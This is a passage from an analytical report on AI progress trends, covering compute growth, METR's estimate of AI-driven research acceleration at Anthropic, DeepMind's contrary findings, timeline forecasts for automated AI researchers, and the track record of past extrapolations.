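OpenAI's rate, a doubling of compute every 3.4 months, soon stopped holding. At that rate, GPT-3, released in 2020, would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it used at most about twice as much. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, and a trend line that ends on such a point will usually be too steep. The longer records are more consistent with one another, which is some reason to prefer them.

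### What could be driving all of it

Compute is probably a large part of why AI capability kept rising as methods changed, because it carries over from one method to the next. Developers use it to train larger networks, to let models practice on huge numbers of problems, and to run many agents at once.

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, as Kurzweil reports, falling prices account for a factor of about 1.7 a year. The other factor of 2.7 has to come from larger budgets and longer training runs. If it all came from budgets, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $19 trillion in ten years, more than a tenth of the world economy's current annual output. Spending can drive the trend at this rate for a few more years, but not for another ten.

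AI's own work on AI research could become the next driver of capability growth. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

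The estimate depends heavily on how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

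A single jump can look like a faster trend when the record is short. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, and one year a company releases a much larger model that adds a one-time 10 points. The index gains 25 points that year, so progress seems about 1.7 times as fast as usual. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and suspected a similar jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. Another year of data would help to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend.

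Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

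A steady index is evidence against a large speed-up across the whole industry, but it doesn't show that AI labor contributes nothing. The work may have become harder about as fast as AI made it easier. In late November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

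The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, gave METR's estimate great weight. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. All the forecasters now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

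The group supports the date with several calculations that give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's account of its own productivity, and an error in either would shift the results that rely on it together. The group was right to take a surprising result seriously, since its old model had failed a test. But the new date depends mainly on about a year of unusual progress at one company.

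Their earlier forecasts also changed with the measurements. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave the switch to version 1.1 of METR's tasks as one reason they expected automated coding sooner (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by only about six months. As with estimates of the brain's computing power, when the trend is steep, the forecast depends less on the exact threshold than on whether the trend continues. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for other methods, partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

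### The forecast record

Forecasters who doubted the trends have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

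In March 2025 Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and his projections were too low. But he correctly predicted that the four drivers he had identified (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking before answering and software for agents) would keep working through the period.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update reports a horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, which is around Cotra's 80th percentile.

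An even larger forecasting error concerned tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Researchers had extended the trend from 2019 to April 2026, and their median forecast was a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, a level they had forecast to be years away.

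Some predictions were also too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Naam's comparison suggests that the group's original scenario, *AI 2027*, overstated what models can do on real work by a factor of more than 100.

The record is good evidence that people shouldn't dismiss an AI trend merely because its continuation sounds extreme. It is weaker evidence that extrapolation is accurate, since several extrapolations were too low. Todd's forecasts also cover overlapping periods, so a single surprise, such as the success of reinforcement learning, could have made most of them wrong at once. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

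### One year ahead and ten

A forecast for the next year can rely on methods developers already use and, largely, on chips they have already bought or ordered. The choice of trend also matters little over a year. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 months (since 2019, original tasks) | 130 hours | 2,900 work-years |
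| 131 days (since 2023, version 1.1) | 280 hours | 4.9 million work-years |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 400 hours | 220 million work-years |

After one year, the highest forecast is about three times the lowest, which isn't much more than the uncertainty in the horizon. It is reasonable to expect something in this range for software tasks with checkable answers, and slower gains on work that needs judgment. A forecaster who predicted no growth would need a specific reason, such as a legal pause or a shortage of chips.

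After ten years, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 75,000. Even if the mechanism doesn't change, Farmer and Lafond's error formula implies that, for a trend estimated from seven yearly changes, a typical error of a factor of two after one year grows to a factor of about 25 after ten. It also becomes unclear what the forecasts would mean, because METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, and there may be no such task that would take one person 2,900 years.

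Ten more years of growth would also probably need new methods, since budgets can't keep rising at the current rate. Based on the two transitions so far, the rule applied to computing gives a 75 percent chance that another will succeed, but it doesn't predict how large that transition will be. AI researchers might find the new methods faster than people would. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI systems will do most AI research for about nine of those ten years, and none of the data behind the trend comes from such a period.
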